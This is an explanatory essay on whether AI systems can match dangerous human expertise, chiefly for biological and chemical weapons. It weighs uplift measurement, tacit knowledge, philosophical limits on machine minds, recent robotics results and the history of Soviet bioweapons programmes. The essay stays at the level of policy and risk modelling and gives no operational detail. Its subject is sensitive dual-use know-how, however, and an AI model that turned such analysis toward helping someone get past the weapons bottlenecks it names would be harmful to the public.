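# Whether AI Can Match Any Harmful Human Capability, and What Limits the Harm

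## What the question means: ability, help and harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write software, answer expert-level science questions and guide people through technical work, and the same abilities could help someone who wants to do harm. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether AI can do everything a dangerous expert can do, and how much harm would follow if it could. The debate centres on biological and chemical weapons and on attacks on computer systems, because in those fields a few skilled people could, in theory, hurt a very large number of others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence commissioned by governments, that several developers released models with extra safeguards (measures to refuse, block or detect harmful use) in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models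 could help beginners develop such weapons.

Some of the disagreement arises because people use the same words for different claims. One listener takes "AI can do what a weapons scientist does" as a claim about ability, that the system could do the task itself. Another takes it as a claim about help, that a person gets further with the system than without it. A third takes it as a forecast of harm, that more people will get hurt.

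Ability, help and harm do not always occur together. An AI system may be able to do a task yet help nobody with it, because it refuses the request, the user cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, or the user would have managed anyway. It can also help with a task it could not do itself, as a librarian can help a surgeon. Help may not lead to harm if the person lacks a material, gets caught, or never intended harm.

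Ability, help and harm also call for different evidence. Developers usually test ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring a model. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions", so a high score on written questions about a procedure shows only an ability to answer written questions about it. To learn whether AI helps, researchers have to compare how people work with it and without it. Harm depends on facts that neither kind of test measures, such as how many people want to attack anyone and how well the victims' society copes.

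An estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, illustrates how much harm depends on factors other than AI's abilities. If AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to carry out a certain demanding piece of laboratory work, and also let them draw up a worrying plan of attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI equates that rise to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the rise in probability implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. No test of an AI system could measure that number, but the result depends on it as much as on anything about AI. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records arrived at similar middle estimates, all with wide uncertainty.

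### What a harmful act takes

A fairly tame crime, the forging of an old painting, is enough to show the ingredients.

- **Intent.** Somebody has to want to deceive a buyer, and to go on wanting it for as long as the work takes.
- **Explicit knowledge** is what a reader can follow from the page: the painter's dates, habits and favourite subjects.
- **Tacit knowledge** is the eye and the hand, which no book on the painter confers.
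- **Materials**, here canvas and paint that will pass for old.
- **Equipment**, here a studio and its tools.
- **Access** to the place or people the act depends on. The forger needs a dealer who will look at the picture.
- **Organisation**: the painter, the seller and whoever vouches for the picture's past have to work together and keep quiet.
- **Time**, including time in which nobody notices.

A chatbot adds most directly to explicit knowledge. Its effect on the rest is less consistent and depends on who is using it. Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biological risk at Cambridge, makes this point about biological weapons. She says the usefulness of AI varies with the stage of the work, the people involved and what they can already do and absorb, and she calls the move from design into the physical world a "significant pinch point". She treats motive separately, since someone with every tool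 must still want to cause this kind of harm, but she thinks AI can affect motive too. People already use AI to shape public narratives, and such narratives could make these weapons seem more useful or more acceptable than they do now.

Almost every item on the list has innocent uses, which is what the term *dual use* refers to. The term first described engineering and information technology that could serve civilian or military ends with little change. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) gives the sense now usual in the life sciences, which is that the same research can serve peaceful purposes or be misused for warfare or terrorism. Knowledge, tools and materials can all be dual-use. A laboratory skill that helps in making a vaccine is the same skill when someone else has it, so nobody can separate an AI system's harmful abilities from its useful ones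 by looking at the abilities alone.

### Know-how that stays off the page

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to put into words and usually gain by practice or by working beside others. The standard summary is the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into types, and Revill and Jefferson applied his division to biology and weapons programmes. Jefferson and colleagues draw on that work.

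People could write down some tacit knowledge but seldom do, because they can't be bothered, want to keep an advantage, think it would take too long, or don't realise that a reader would need it. Collins calls this weak tacit knowledge. Bodily skill can't be taught by description alone. A person can describe how to ride a bicycle in perfect detail and the listener will still fall off, so the learner has to acquire the skill by trial and error or from a master. Communal knowledge is held by a working team as a whole, not by any single member, and develops as specialists from different fields deal with each other daily. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, adds that it tends to vanish when the team splits up, because each member leaves with only a personal share. She also counts an organisation's habits and work structure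 as a store of know-how.

Much of the later argument depends on this division. An AI system might plausibly supply unwritten tips, by piecing together scattered remarks or answering a question that textbooks skip. It is harder to see how it could teach bodily skill through a screen, and harder still communal knowledge, though neither is obviously out of reach for machines that do the handling themselves. The two sides also use the term "tacit knowledge" differently. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems can provide "some kinds of" tacit knowledge, and give help with troubleshooting laboratory work as their example. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies, in effect, that step-by-step advice is explicit knowledge however good it is, and that a user without a grounding in the field cannot judge whether it is right. Both could be describing the same chatbot correctly, so the test between them would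 be whether people who receive the advice then succeed.

### Help compared with what?

The usual word for this is *uplift*, meaning how much better someone does at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had. Measuring it requires knowing how well people would do with those other resources alone. Suppose 60% of a group finish a task with an AI system (an invented figure). If 55% would have finished without it, the uplift is five percentage points, and if 10% would have, it is fifty.

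In the small laboratory pilot that *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes, the volunteers without AI mostly completed the procedure anyway. If the researchers had observed only people with AI, they might have credited the AI with successes that ordinary effort explains. For the same reason, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, first estimate the risk from attackers who use little or no AI, and then ask what AI adds.

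The comparison depends on what we choose to count as "without AI", though. We might compare against a person who has the internet, or against one who has last year's models. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the extra risk from releasing one particular model, compared with everything already available. A new model could add almost no marginal risk even if AI as a whole adds a lot of risk.

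Organisations use the word "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND means any gain in human performance from access to AI, Britain's AI Security Institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant changes in the model's own performance from one version to the next. Two statements that a model gives "little uplift" may therefore refer to different things.

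The cleanest way to measure uplift is a randomized controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so that a difference in results reflects the AI and not the kind of person who likes using it. The comparison can still be distorted if people in the no-AI group secretly use a chatbot or the developer updates the model partway through. The participants may also be unrepresentative. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, cautions that AI company employees may be more technically sophisticated than many of the attackers they stand in for.

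The same result can also look alarming or trivial if a report gives only the absolute change or only the relative change. Rises from 1% to 3% and from 50% to 52% are both gains of two percentage points, but the first triples the original figure and the second raises it by only 4%.

### Two simple models of a hard project

To get from help to harm, analysts need some account of how the parts of a project combine. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, start from a short formula for any one route to harm:

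expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The harm due to AI is this quantity with AI minus the quantity without it, summed over all routes. AI could raise any of the three terms. A system that made nobody more skilled could still increase harm by making attempts cheap enough for many more people to try.

Most of the dispute is about the middle term. Anterola and colleagues break it into stages that must all succeed, and multiply their chances together. In an example with invented numbers, a hypothetical project has five independent stages, each with a 0.5 chance of success. The chance of getting through all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance of success at one stage to 0.9, the overall chance rises to about 6%. If it raises all five to 0.9, the overall chance rises to about 59%.

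In another model, the scarcest ingredient alone decides the outcome. Nineteenth-century agricultural scientists said that crops short of one nutrient do not grow better when the farmer adds more of the others. The missing ingredient is the *bottleneck*, which stops an effort however plentiful the rest are. If each of five ingredients has a level of 0.5, on a scale where 1 is everything the project needs, the result equals the lowest level, 0.5.

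| Invented case | Stages multiply: chance of success | Scarcest ingredient decides: level reached |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 0.5 | 3% | 0.5 |
| One raised to 0.9 | 6% | 0.5 |
| Four raised to 0.9 | 33% | 0.5 |
| All five raised to 0.9 | 59% | 0.9 |

The two columns measure different things, so only the changes down each column can be compared. The models' results differ most in the row for four raised ingredients. When stages multiply, help with four out of five makes success about ten times as likely, but under the bottleneck model it has no effect.

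The models are more similar than the table suggests, because a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. If one stage has a probability of 0.01 and the other four have 0.5, the overall chance is about 0.06%. Raising those four to 0.9 increases it to about 0.66%, which is again roughly a tenfold rise but still under the 1% ceiling set by the hard stage. So a person who thinks in bottlenecks and a person who multiplies can agree on the arithmetic but report it very differently, with one stressing that the risk rose tenfold and the other that it stayed below 1%. Which of these matters more depends on the other two terms of the formula, how many people are trying and how bad a success would be.

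### Where both models go wrong

Real stages depend on each other. Multiplying is exact if each figure is the chance of passing a stage *given* that the group has passed all the earlier ones, as Anterola and colleagues specify. But people estimating the figures tend to picture an average group at every stage, when the groups that reach stage four are well above average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one group in ten is skilled and has a 0.95 chance at each stage, while the other nine each have a 0.45 chance. The average chance at the first stage is still 0.5, but the average chance of completing all five is about 9% instead of 3%, and the skilled tenth accounts for more than four-fifths of the successes.

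How well attackers carry out one stage of an attack also affects later stages. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats each stage as a simple success or failure and describes this as a strong assumption. Some preparatory steps can hardly fail, but they can be done well or badly, and the difference shows up later. An analyst who looked for the benefit of AI only at the step where people used it would miss this later benefit.

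Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If a group gets three tries instead of one at each of five stages, with a 0.5 chance per try, its chance of passing a stage rises to 0.875 and its chance of passing all five rises from about 3% to about 51%, with no gain in skill. This calculation is generous because it assumes that the tries are independent and that the group can tell when it has failed. It also ignores the materials and time that every extra try uses up, and the extra chance it gives the authorities to notice. Still, the 3% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the group gets only one try at each stage. Alternative routes have a similar effect. If either of two independent methods will do for a stage, and each has a 0.5 chance of working, the chance of passing that stage is 0.75.

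People also learn from failure. A group that works out what went wrong does better next time, but if it settles on the wrong explanation, it may repeat the error for months. AI advice could make either outcome more likely. The laboratory pilot's report recommends recording the number and type of mistakes at each part of a procedure, as well as whether people finished, partly to find out how AI changes the way beginners react to errors.

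### Three views, and where they part

One view is that AI could in principle match any human ability. A trained scientist is a physical system, and no known law of nature or logic would keep a machine from doing the same mental and manual work. This is a claim about possible ability, and it doesn't predict when, or whether, machines will be built that have it.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes another view, that the need for skill and organisation limits harm. On her reading of past weapons programmes, the main obstacles were building up tacit knowledge and fitting the stages of the work together, while lack of access to technology seldom stopped anyone. She objects in particular to assessments that infer the danger of the whole process from one early stage.

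Others think these barriers are weaker than they look. They suspect that much so-called tacit knowledge has simply never been written down, and they expect patient AI tutoring and automated equipment to gradually overcome much of the rest.

The in-principle view and the skill-and-organisation view can both be true, because the first is about what machines could eventually do and the second is about what people can do now. The sharper conflict is over how long the skill barrier will last. Even Revill and Jefferson, who want analysts to take tacit knowledge more seriously, accept that information technology has already eroded parts of it. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, describe a conundrum for synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer. If tacit knowledge stays important in the field, outsiders will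 struggle and the worry about misuse shrinks, but if engineering removes the need for it, the worry grows. Enthusiasts therefore cannot consistently tell the public that biology will become easy to engineer while telling security officials that it will stay hard.

The views also differ on which of the simple models is closer to the truth. Someone who believes in a single, hard-to-remove bottleneck will give little weight to AI help anywhere else, while someone who thinks in terms of stages, retries and alternative routes will count all of it.

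They also have different people in mind. Bengio and colleagues find the effect on real-world risk substantially uncertain and report a continuing debate over whether AI mainly enables novices or mainly makes existing experts more efficient. The earlier example with invented groups suggests why this matters. Raising all nine unskilled groups' chance of success at every stage from 0.45 to 0.55 adds about 0.3 expected successes, while one additional skilled group deciding to try adds nearly 0.8.

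## The view that AI can match any human ability

The case for this view is short enough to number.

1. Human abilities arise from physical processes, in brains and bodies and in their dealings with the world around them.
2. Whatever one physical process achieves, some other physical system could achieve too.
3. So no human ability is out of a machine's reach in principle.

Few scientists dispute the claim that physical processes produce human abilities. Damage to specific parts of the brain takes away specific abilities, anaesthetics suspend most abilities at once, and nobody has found a skill that survives without a working nervous system. Someone who believes that a non-physical soul does part of the thinking can reject the argument at this step.

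The view depends mostly on the claim that another physical system could do the same. This is plausible because we define most abilities by their results. Aeroplanes fly without flapping, and pocket calculators do sums without neurons. Whether the machine would understand or feel anything is a separate question that hardly matters for harm. But the claim is trivially true if "another physical system" can be a newborn baby, who could grow up to be a surgeon. It is informative about AI only if it covers systems that engineers could build, and people usually have in mind programs running on digital computers. That version of the claim is much stronger, and most of the philosophical objections are to that version.

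A few abilities are exceptions to this argument because they depend on a person's standing. A judge can send someone to prison because the state appointed the judge, and a machine without that appointment could not do so by producing the same words.

### What the Church–Turing thesis adds

People who apply the argument to digital computers often cite the Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reached separately in 1936. Turing imagined a clerk with a pencil and unlimited paper, following a fixed list of instructions without any ingenuity. He then described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape, and argued that it could compute anything the clerk could. Church started from a different definition, which turned out to cover exactly the same functions. The thesis is not a theorem, because "what the clerk could do" is an informal idea, but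 every serious attempt to make that idea precise has produced the same set of functions. An ordinary laptop, given enough memory and time, can compute whatever Turing's machine can.

The Church–Turing thesis implies that if somebody can turn an ability into step-by-step rules, a computer can follow them. It leaves open whether a surgeon's ability, or a forger's, is a matter of following such rules. Applying the thesis to the brain requires a stronger claim, now often called the physical Church–Turing thesis. The physicist David Deutsch stated a version of it in 1985, on which a universal computing machine could simulate any finite physical system. No known process clearly violates this claim, but it is a conjecture about physics rather than a result in logic, and at least one eminent physicist, Roger Penrose, disagrees with it.

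Even if Deutsch is right, the thesis only concerns what a machine could compute with unlimited time and memory. A faithful simulation of a brain might therefore be possible in principle but take longer than the age of the universe to run. People could also know that a program exists without knowing how to find it. Physical abilities need a body as well as a program, because simulating an arm doesn't move real objects the way simulating addition produces a real sum.

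The in-principle view does not need the Church–Turing thesis if "AI" includes any machine that could be built, digital or not. But the conclusion is then less informative about the AI systems that companies are making.

### Gödel's theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known attempt to prove that minds can do things computers can't is *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), by the philosopher J. R. Lucas. Thirty years earlier, Kurt Gödel had shown that for any set of formal rules F rich enough for arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F is consistent, F cannot prove G, and so G is true. Lucas argued that a computer is such a set of rules in hardware. He said that for any computer offered as a copy of his mind, he could find its G and see that G is true, while the computer couldn't prove it. He concluded that no computer is a copy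 of his mind.

Hilary Putnam had identified the weak point in Lucas's argument a year earlier. Lucas can see that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, but F can normally prove that too. To conclude that G is true, Lucas must know that F is consistent. Nobody is in a position to know this for a system as complex as a human brain, or a program that matched one. Mathematicians can be wrong about consistency even for systems they designed themselves. Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction in it. Lucas replied that anyone who proposes a machine as a model of a mind should vouch for its consistency. But a defender of AI can decline, and say that people are mostly reliable and sometimes inconsistent, and that a machine could be the same.

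Penrose rebuilt the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concludes, more cautiously, that human mathematicians do not establish truths by an algorithm that they could know to be sound. They might still use an algorithm that is slightly unsound or too complicated for anyone to verify, but Penrose finds both possibilities implausible. He infers that the brain uses undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate, and has looked for it in quantum effects inside nerve cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such effects would disappear in far less than a billionth of a second, too quickly to play a part in thinking. Penrose accepts that minds are physical, so even if he is right, his argument rules out only digital computers, not every kind of machine.

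Arguments about Gödel sentences also seem irrelevant to harm, because no dangerous skill consists of recognizing that such sentences are true.

The clearest evidence for AI reasoning now comes from mathematics, the field where Lucas and Penrose located the human advantage. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

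A day later the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, describes their four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check on university computers, which covered all 175,187 files and found that the proof relies on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

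People have been slower to understand the result than to become certain of it. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions and proves none of them outright. This is almost the reverse of the situation that interested Polanyi, since every step is written down but hardly anyone yet understands the whole.

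Gödel's theorem applies to Lean, so there are truths Lean can never prove, but that didn't prevent this proof. There are two better reasons not to generalise too quickly from this result. Alpöge and Claude found the proof together, so we can't tell from it what Claude would have managed alone. Mathematics also suits a machine unusually well, because software can check immediately, using only some electricity, whether a step is right, while laboratory workers have no such check.

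### How a machine can learn a skill nobody has stated

Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell seems to count directly against the view that AI can match any human ability. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he gives the example of a face, which we can recognize among a thousand others without being able to say how. If people with a skill cannot state its rules, it seems that no programmer can write them down for a computer. The economist David Autor named this difficulty "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014 and used it to explain why computers had taken over so much clerical work and so little cleaning.

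The reply is that a programmer no longer has to write the rules. Suppose a wholesaler can tell a ripe melon but can't explain how. For each melon an engineer records two readings between 0 and 1, the dullness of the thud when someone taps it (*a*) and the yellowness of the patch where it lay on the ground (*b*). The engineer also records the wholesaler's verdict, 1 for ripe and 0 for unripe. A program guesses the verdict from a score:

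score = *w*₁ × *a* + *w*₂ × *b*

Both weights start at 0.5. The first melon has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2, so it scores 0.5. The wholesaler calls it ripe, so the score was 0.5 too low. The program raises each weight in proportion to the error and to the reading that the weight multiplies. With a step size of 0.5, *w*₁ goes up by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, and *w*₂ by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. The same melon would now score 0.67, which is closer to the verdict. After thousands of melons, the weights settle near values that reflect how closely the wholesaler's judgement follows the thud and the patch, which the wholesaler never stated and may not know.

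Modern systems work on the same principle with billions of weights:

new weights = old weights − step size × slope of the average error

The slope, or gradient, shows which way and how steeply the error changes with each weight. Because the weights are arranged in many layers, the system can also work out its own readings from raw pictures or sound, whereas an engineer had to choose them for the melon program. A language model learns from text, with the next word as the verdict. A robot can learn from recordings of a human operator's movements. Some systems learn by trial and error without a teacher, so they aren't limited to the human level. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules of the board game Go and practised against itself, won 100 games to 0 against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

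The idea predates the recent success of neural networks. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Meta-DENDRAL, a Stanford program from the early decades of AI that learned from examples how to interpret mass spectra, the readings chemists use to work out what a molecule is made of.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that what a network learns in training could itself count as tacit knowledge. It borrows the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge as a rule that a system represents only implicitly but that still causes its behaviour. The melon weights come close to meeting this definition. The debate about weapons uses the term in a different sense. A language model could have implicit rules for English grammar, and so have tacit knowledge as Davies defines it, without having anything like a technician's manual skill.

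Learning from examples solves Polanyi's problem in principle, but only if the examples contain what the expert is responding to. If a melon wholesaler judges by smell, a machine that can't detect smell won't learn the skill from seeing more melons. Similarly, the internet holds an enormous amount of text but very little about how hard to grip a wet glass. Google named the need for large amounts of physical data as one of the difficulties of robotics, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

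### Bodies, and how well robots now use them

Hubert Dreyfus thought AI had a deeper problem than missing rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption, common among AI researchers then, that intelligence consists in applying rules to a stock of facts. He said that beginners apply rules, but an experienced driver sees what the situation requires and responds. In his view, people notice what matters because they have bodies, needs and a long history of getting around in the world. He thought this background could not be captured in a list of facts, because each fact would need further facts to specify when it applies.

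Dreyfus's criticism of the AI of his day holds up well, and the field largely abandoned the approach. Learning from examples avoids the regress, because nobody has to list anything. In the introduction to the 1992 edition, Dreyfus granted that his original argument doesn't apply to neural networks. He argued more narrowly that any set of examples can be extended in many ways, and that a network will extend it as people do only if it shares something like our bodies, needs and vulnerabilities. This is partly a prediction, and language models fit it poorly, since they have no body and yet often continue our examples just as we would. The prediction has done better for physical work.

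One example is an October 2026 test of language models controlling simulated robots, described by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Four leading models beat purpose-built robot controllers at following instructions and judging space, but all four lost to one such controller on tasks like opening doors and pouring. In one trial, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it very awkwardly. When the researchers added a hint to use the handles, it lifted the pot cleanly with both hands. The trial is a strong example for Dreyfus because a human cook would not need the hint, although a single sentence was enough to correct the model's grip.

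For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models attempted ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model got five practice rounds and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded in 43.

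Results varied widely around the average. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Roboticists have known since the 1980s that what people find hard is often easy for machines, and the reverse, a pattern called Moravec's paradox after Hans Moravec. All these tests took place in simulation, so they don't directly measure how well the models would handle real objects.

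Physical robots do better when the job is narrow. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for turning camera images and spoken or written instructions into movement. In a proof of concept with Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the robot took metal brackets from loose bins in the order the production line needed them and placed them in a sorted container. It did this on working production lines in Hungary and Germany.

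Google has not disclosed some of the details needed to interpret the 96% success rate, including the number of trials and how long each took. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. With 2,400 successes out of 2,500, it would likely be within about one percentage point of 96%. Small failure rates also add up. If each pick has a 96% chance of success and picks are independent, the robot has only about an even chance of completing 17 in a row without a mistake.

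The same model's results on other tasks are more modest, though some of its gains over Google's previous system are large. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The tests also included moving liquids with a pipette, a basic laboratory skill.

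These numbers will soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has a reason to find the field exciting, but it also reports that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved. In late 2026, AI's physical skills are well behind its reasoning but catching up quickly, so a safety argument that relies on robots' clumsiness should probably include a date.

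### Knowledge that comes from living in a society

Harry Collins, whose types of tacit knowledge the weapons analysts borrowed, thinks Dreyfus looked for the obstacle in the wrong place. In arguing with him, Collins pointed to Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind and had never used her hands, and she had learned about the world largely from other people's talk and from the books they read to her. She was articulate and well informed all the same. Collins's moral is that a person needs very little body to become a full member of a society, but does need the society. (Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had a body with a front and a back, which moved and felt.)

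Collins returns to the bicycle to explain the distinction. Balancing is a bodily skill, and he sees no deep reason why a machine couldn't have it. But riding in traffic also requires knowing when to catch a driver's eye, which rules people actually follow, and what counts as rude, all of which vary between cities and change over the years. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he argued that such knowledge belongs to the society and that individuals pick it up by living there. He knew of no way to build a machine that could do the same. The communal knowledge in a weapons team is the same kind of knowledge, held by a smaller group.

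The success of neural networks did not change Collins's mind. In a BCS interview about his 2018 book, *Artifictional Intelligence*, he says that human intelligence is "essentially collective", and that engineers who copy the brain are therefore copying the wrong thing. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) calls language models' improvement in handling language startling, and accepts that by learning from the internet they might keep up as human knowledge changes. This is a significant concession, because he had expected machines to fall out of step with a changing society. He now objects that the models have no moral compass and produce fabrications as fluently as facts.

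*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compares how language models gather data with how people build knowledge. For the human side, it returns to a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained how they chose to ignore a fringe paper in their field. Collins has long held that specialists learn this sort of judgement by talking with one another, and that an outsider cannot recover it from the journals, where a paper nobody believes may look just like one everybody believes. A model that learns from published text would be in the outsider's position.

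This is partly right, and it should apply most to new knowledge. People in a laboratory may all know which of three half-working methods it currently trusts, even though this appears nowhere in print. But a model lacks such knowledge because it hasn't had access to it. If a research group let an AI system into its meetings and message threads, the system would have much of the talk that Collins describes. Fabrication is a serious fault, though it matters less where there is a way to catch it. Lean would have rejected a made-up step in the Riemann proof, whereas a beginner following made-up advice at a bench may not discover the error for weeks.

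Collins himself also provided some of the best evidence for how far talk alone can go. In 2006, after many years among gravitational-wave physicists, he and one of the physicists each answered a set of technical questions about the field. Nine researchers compared the answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not decide, and two took Collins for the physicist, although he could not have built a detector. He calls this fluency interactional expertise. It may be the nearest human equivalent to what a language model has, although Collins acquired it through years of conversation and a model learns mostly by reading. Such expertise would be very useful in an adviser but much less useful in someone working alone.

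Collins's argument from society has a gap if it is meant as an objection in principle. Children become members of a society through physical processes, and he gives no reason why a machine that people talked to, corrected and relied on for years could not become one too. The argument is stronger as a warning about how much today's training leaves out.

### From matching every ability to bringing about every outcome

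Even if all these objections failed and AI came to match every human ability, it would not follow that AI could bring about every outcome. Human experts know how to do many things that they cannot get done.

Philosophers distinguish having an ability from having the opportunity to use it. A pianist on a desert island still has the skill to play, but she can't use it without a piano. Similarly, "AI can do what this chemist does" normally means that AI could do it given the chemist's laboratory, supplies, budget and keys, which the chemist needs too.

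Time is the least negotiable of these conditions, because a culture grows at its own rate however clever the person watching it. Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A hypothetical project takes 100 days, 40 for reading, planning and analysis and 60 for waiting on experiments. If AI does the first part 100 times as fast, the project still takes 60.4 days, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. AI could also shorten the waiting by choosing experiments well enough that only half as many are needed. The total would then fall to 30.4 days, a speed-up of about 3.3 times. Running experiments in parallel would save more time, but the project can't be shorter than its longest chain of experiments in which each depends on the result of the one before.

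Permission is harder to classify. Institutions give their experts access, licences and the benefit of the doubt, and can withdraw them, but an AI system cannot gain these through technical skill alone. A believer in the in-principle view may answer that obtaining materials and permission is also a human ability. Some people talk their way past guards, raise money under false pretences or persuade a colleague to help, and an AI that matched every human ability could do the same. This is a fair point, so the need for materials and permission is not a fixed limit. But even the best fraudsters fail quite often, because other people are trying to stop them. King remarks that science suits AI partly because nature does not try to deceive the investigator, but someone planning harm has to deal with the police as well as with nature.

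If an AI could match an expert, many copies of it could also achieve more than one expert could. Training a scientist takes a decade or more, while starting another copy of a program takes very little time. King expects that thousands of AI scientists could one day work on a single problem. An effort that had always failed for lack of skilled people might then succeed, though the copies would still have to share the available lab benches, instruments and supplies.

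How much ability alone can achieve depends on the field. The Riemann proof needed computing power, a mathematician and a library of earlier results, and once it existed it only had to be checked. Breaking into computers is the harmful activity most like this, because the tools and much of the target are software. Laboratory work is much less like it. King, whose robot scientist Adam was forming hypotheses about yeast and testing them with its own equipment in the 2000s, still ranks people above machines in physical grounding and in tacit understanding of experiments. He thinks machines can now do every separate component of science, and that the hard part is combining them into a working system.

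## The view that skill and organisation hold harm back

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of biological weapons programmes also centres on the difficulty King describes, of combining parts that each work separately. An economist by training who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, she wanted to know why so few programmes had achieved much, although most of the materials and equipment have civilian uses and are sold openly. She and Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess such weapons, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and the technicians and managers who had worked with them. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she counts only two successes, the United States and the Soviet Union, and calls even those limited.

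She thinks analysts went wrong by judging biological weapons the way they judge nuclear ones. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make, so it makes sense to judge a nuclear programme by its materials. The materials for biological weapons are easy to get, so analysts who judge by materials conclude that the weapons are easy to make. Even weapons scientists can make this mistake. A Russian scientist told her that terrorists could certainly make a biological weapon, and she asked him to talk her through the whole process. At each stage he thought of something else they would need to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists did the same. Her questions may have led them a little, but people who have had a skill for decades tend to forget that they had to learn it.

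### What the documents left out

Her best-known case is a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that was assigned to produce an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had designed. The institute sent about 400 pages of documentation and a sample of the agent, but the staff at Stepnogorsk tried for two years and failed. The weapon's designers then came from the institute to work beside them, and they still needed three more years. The weapon they produced differed from the original. A second facility had similar trouble when it tried to produce a Soviet smallpox weapon from documents and samples.

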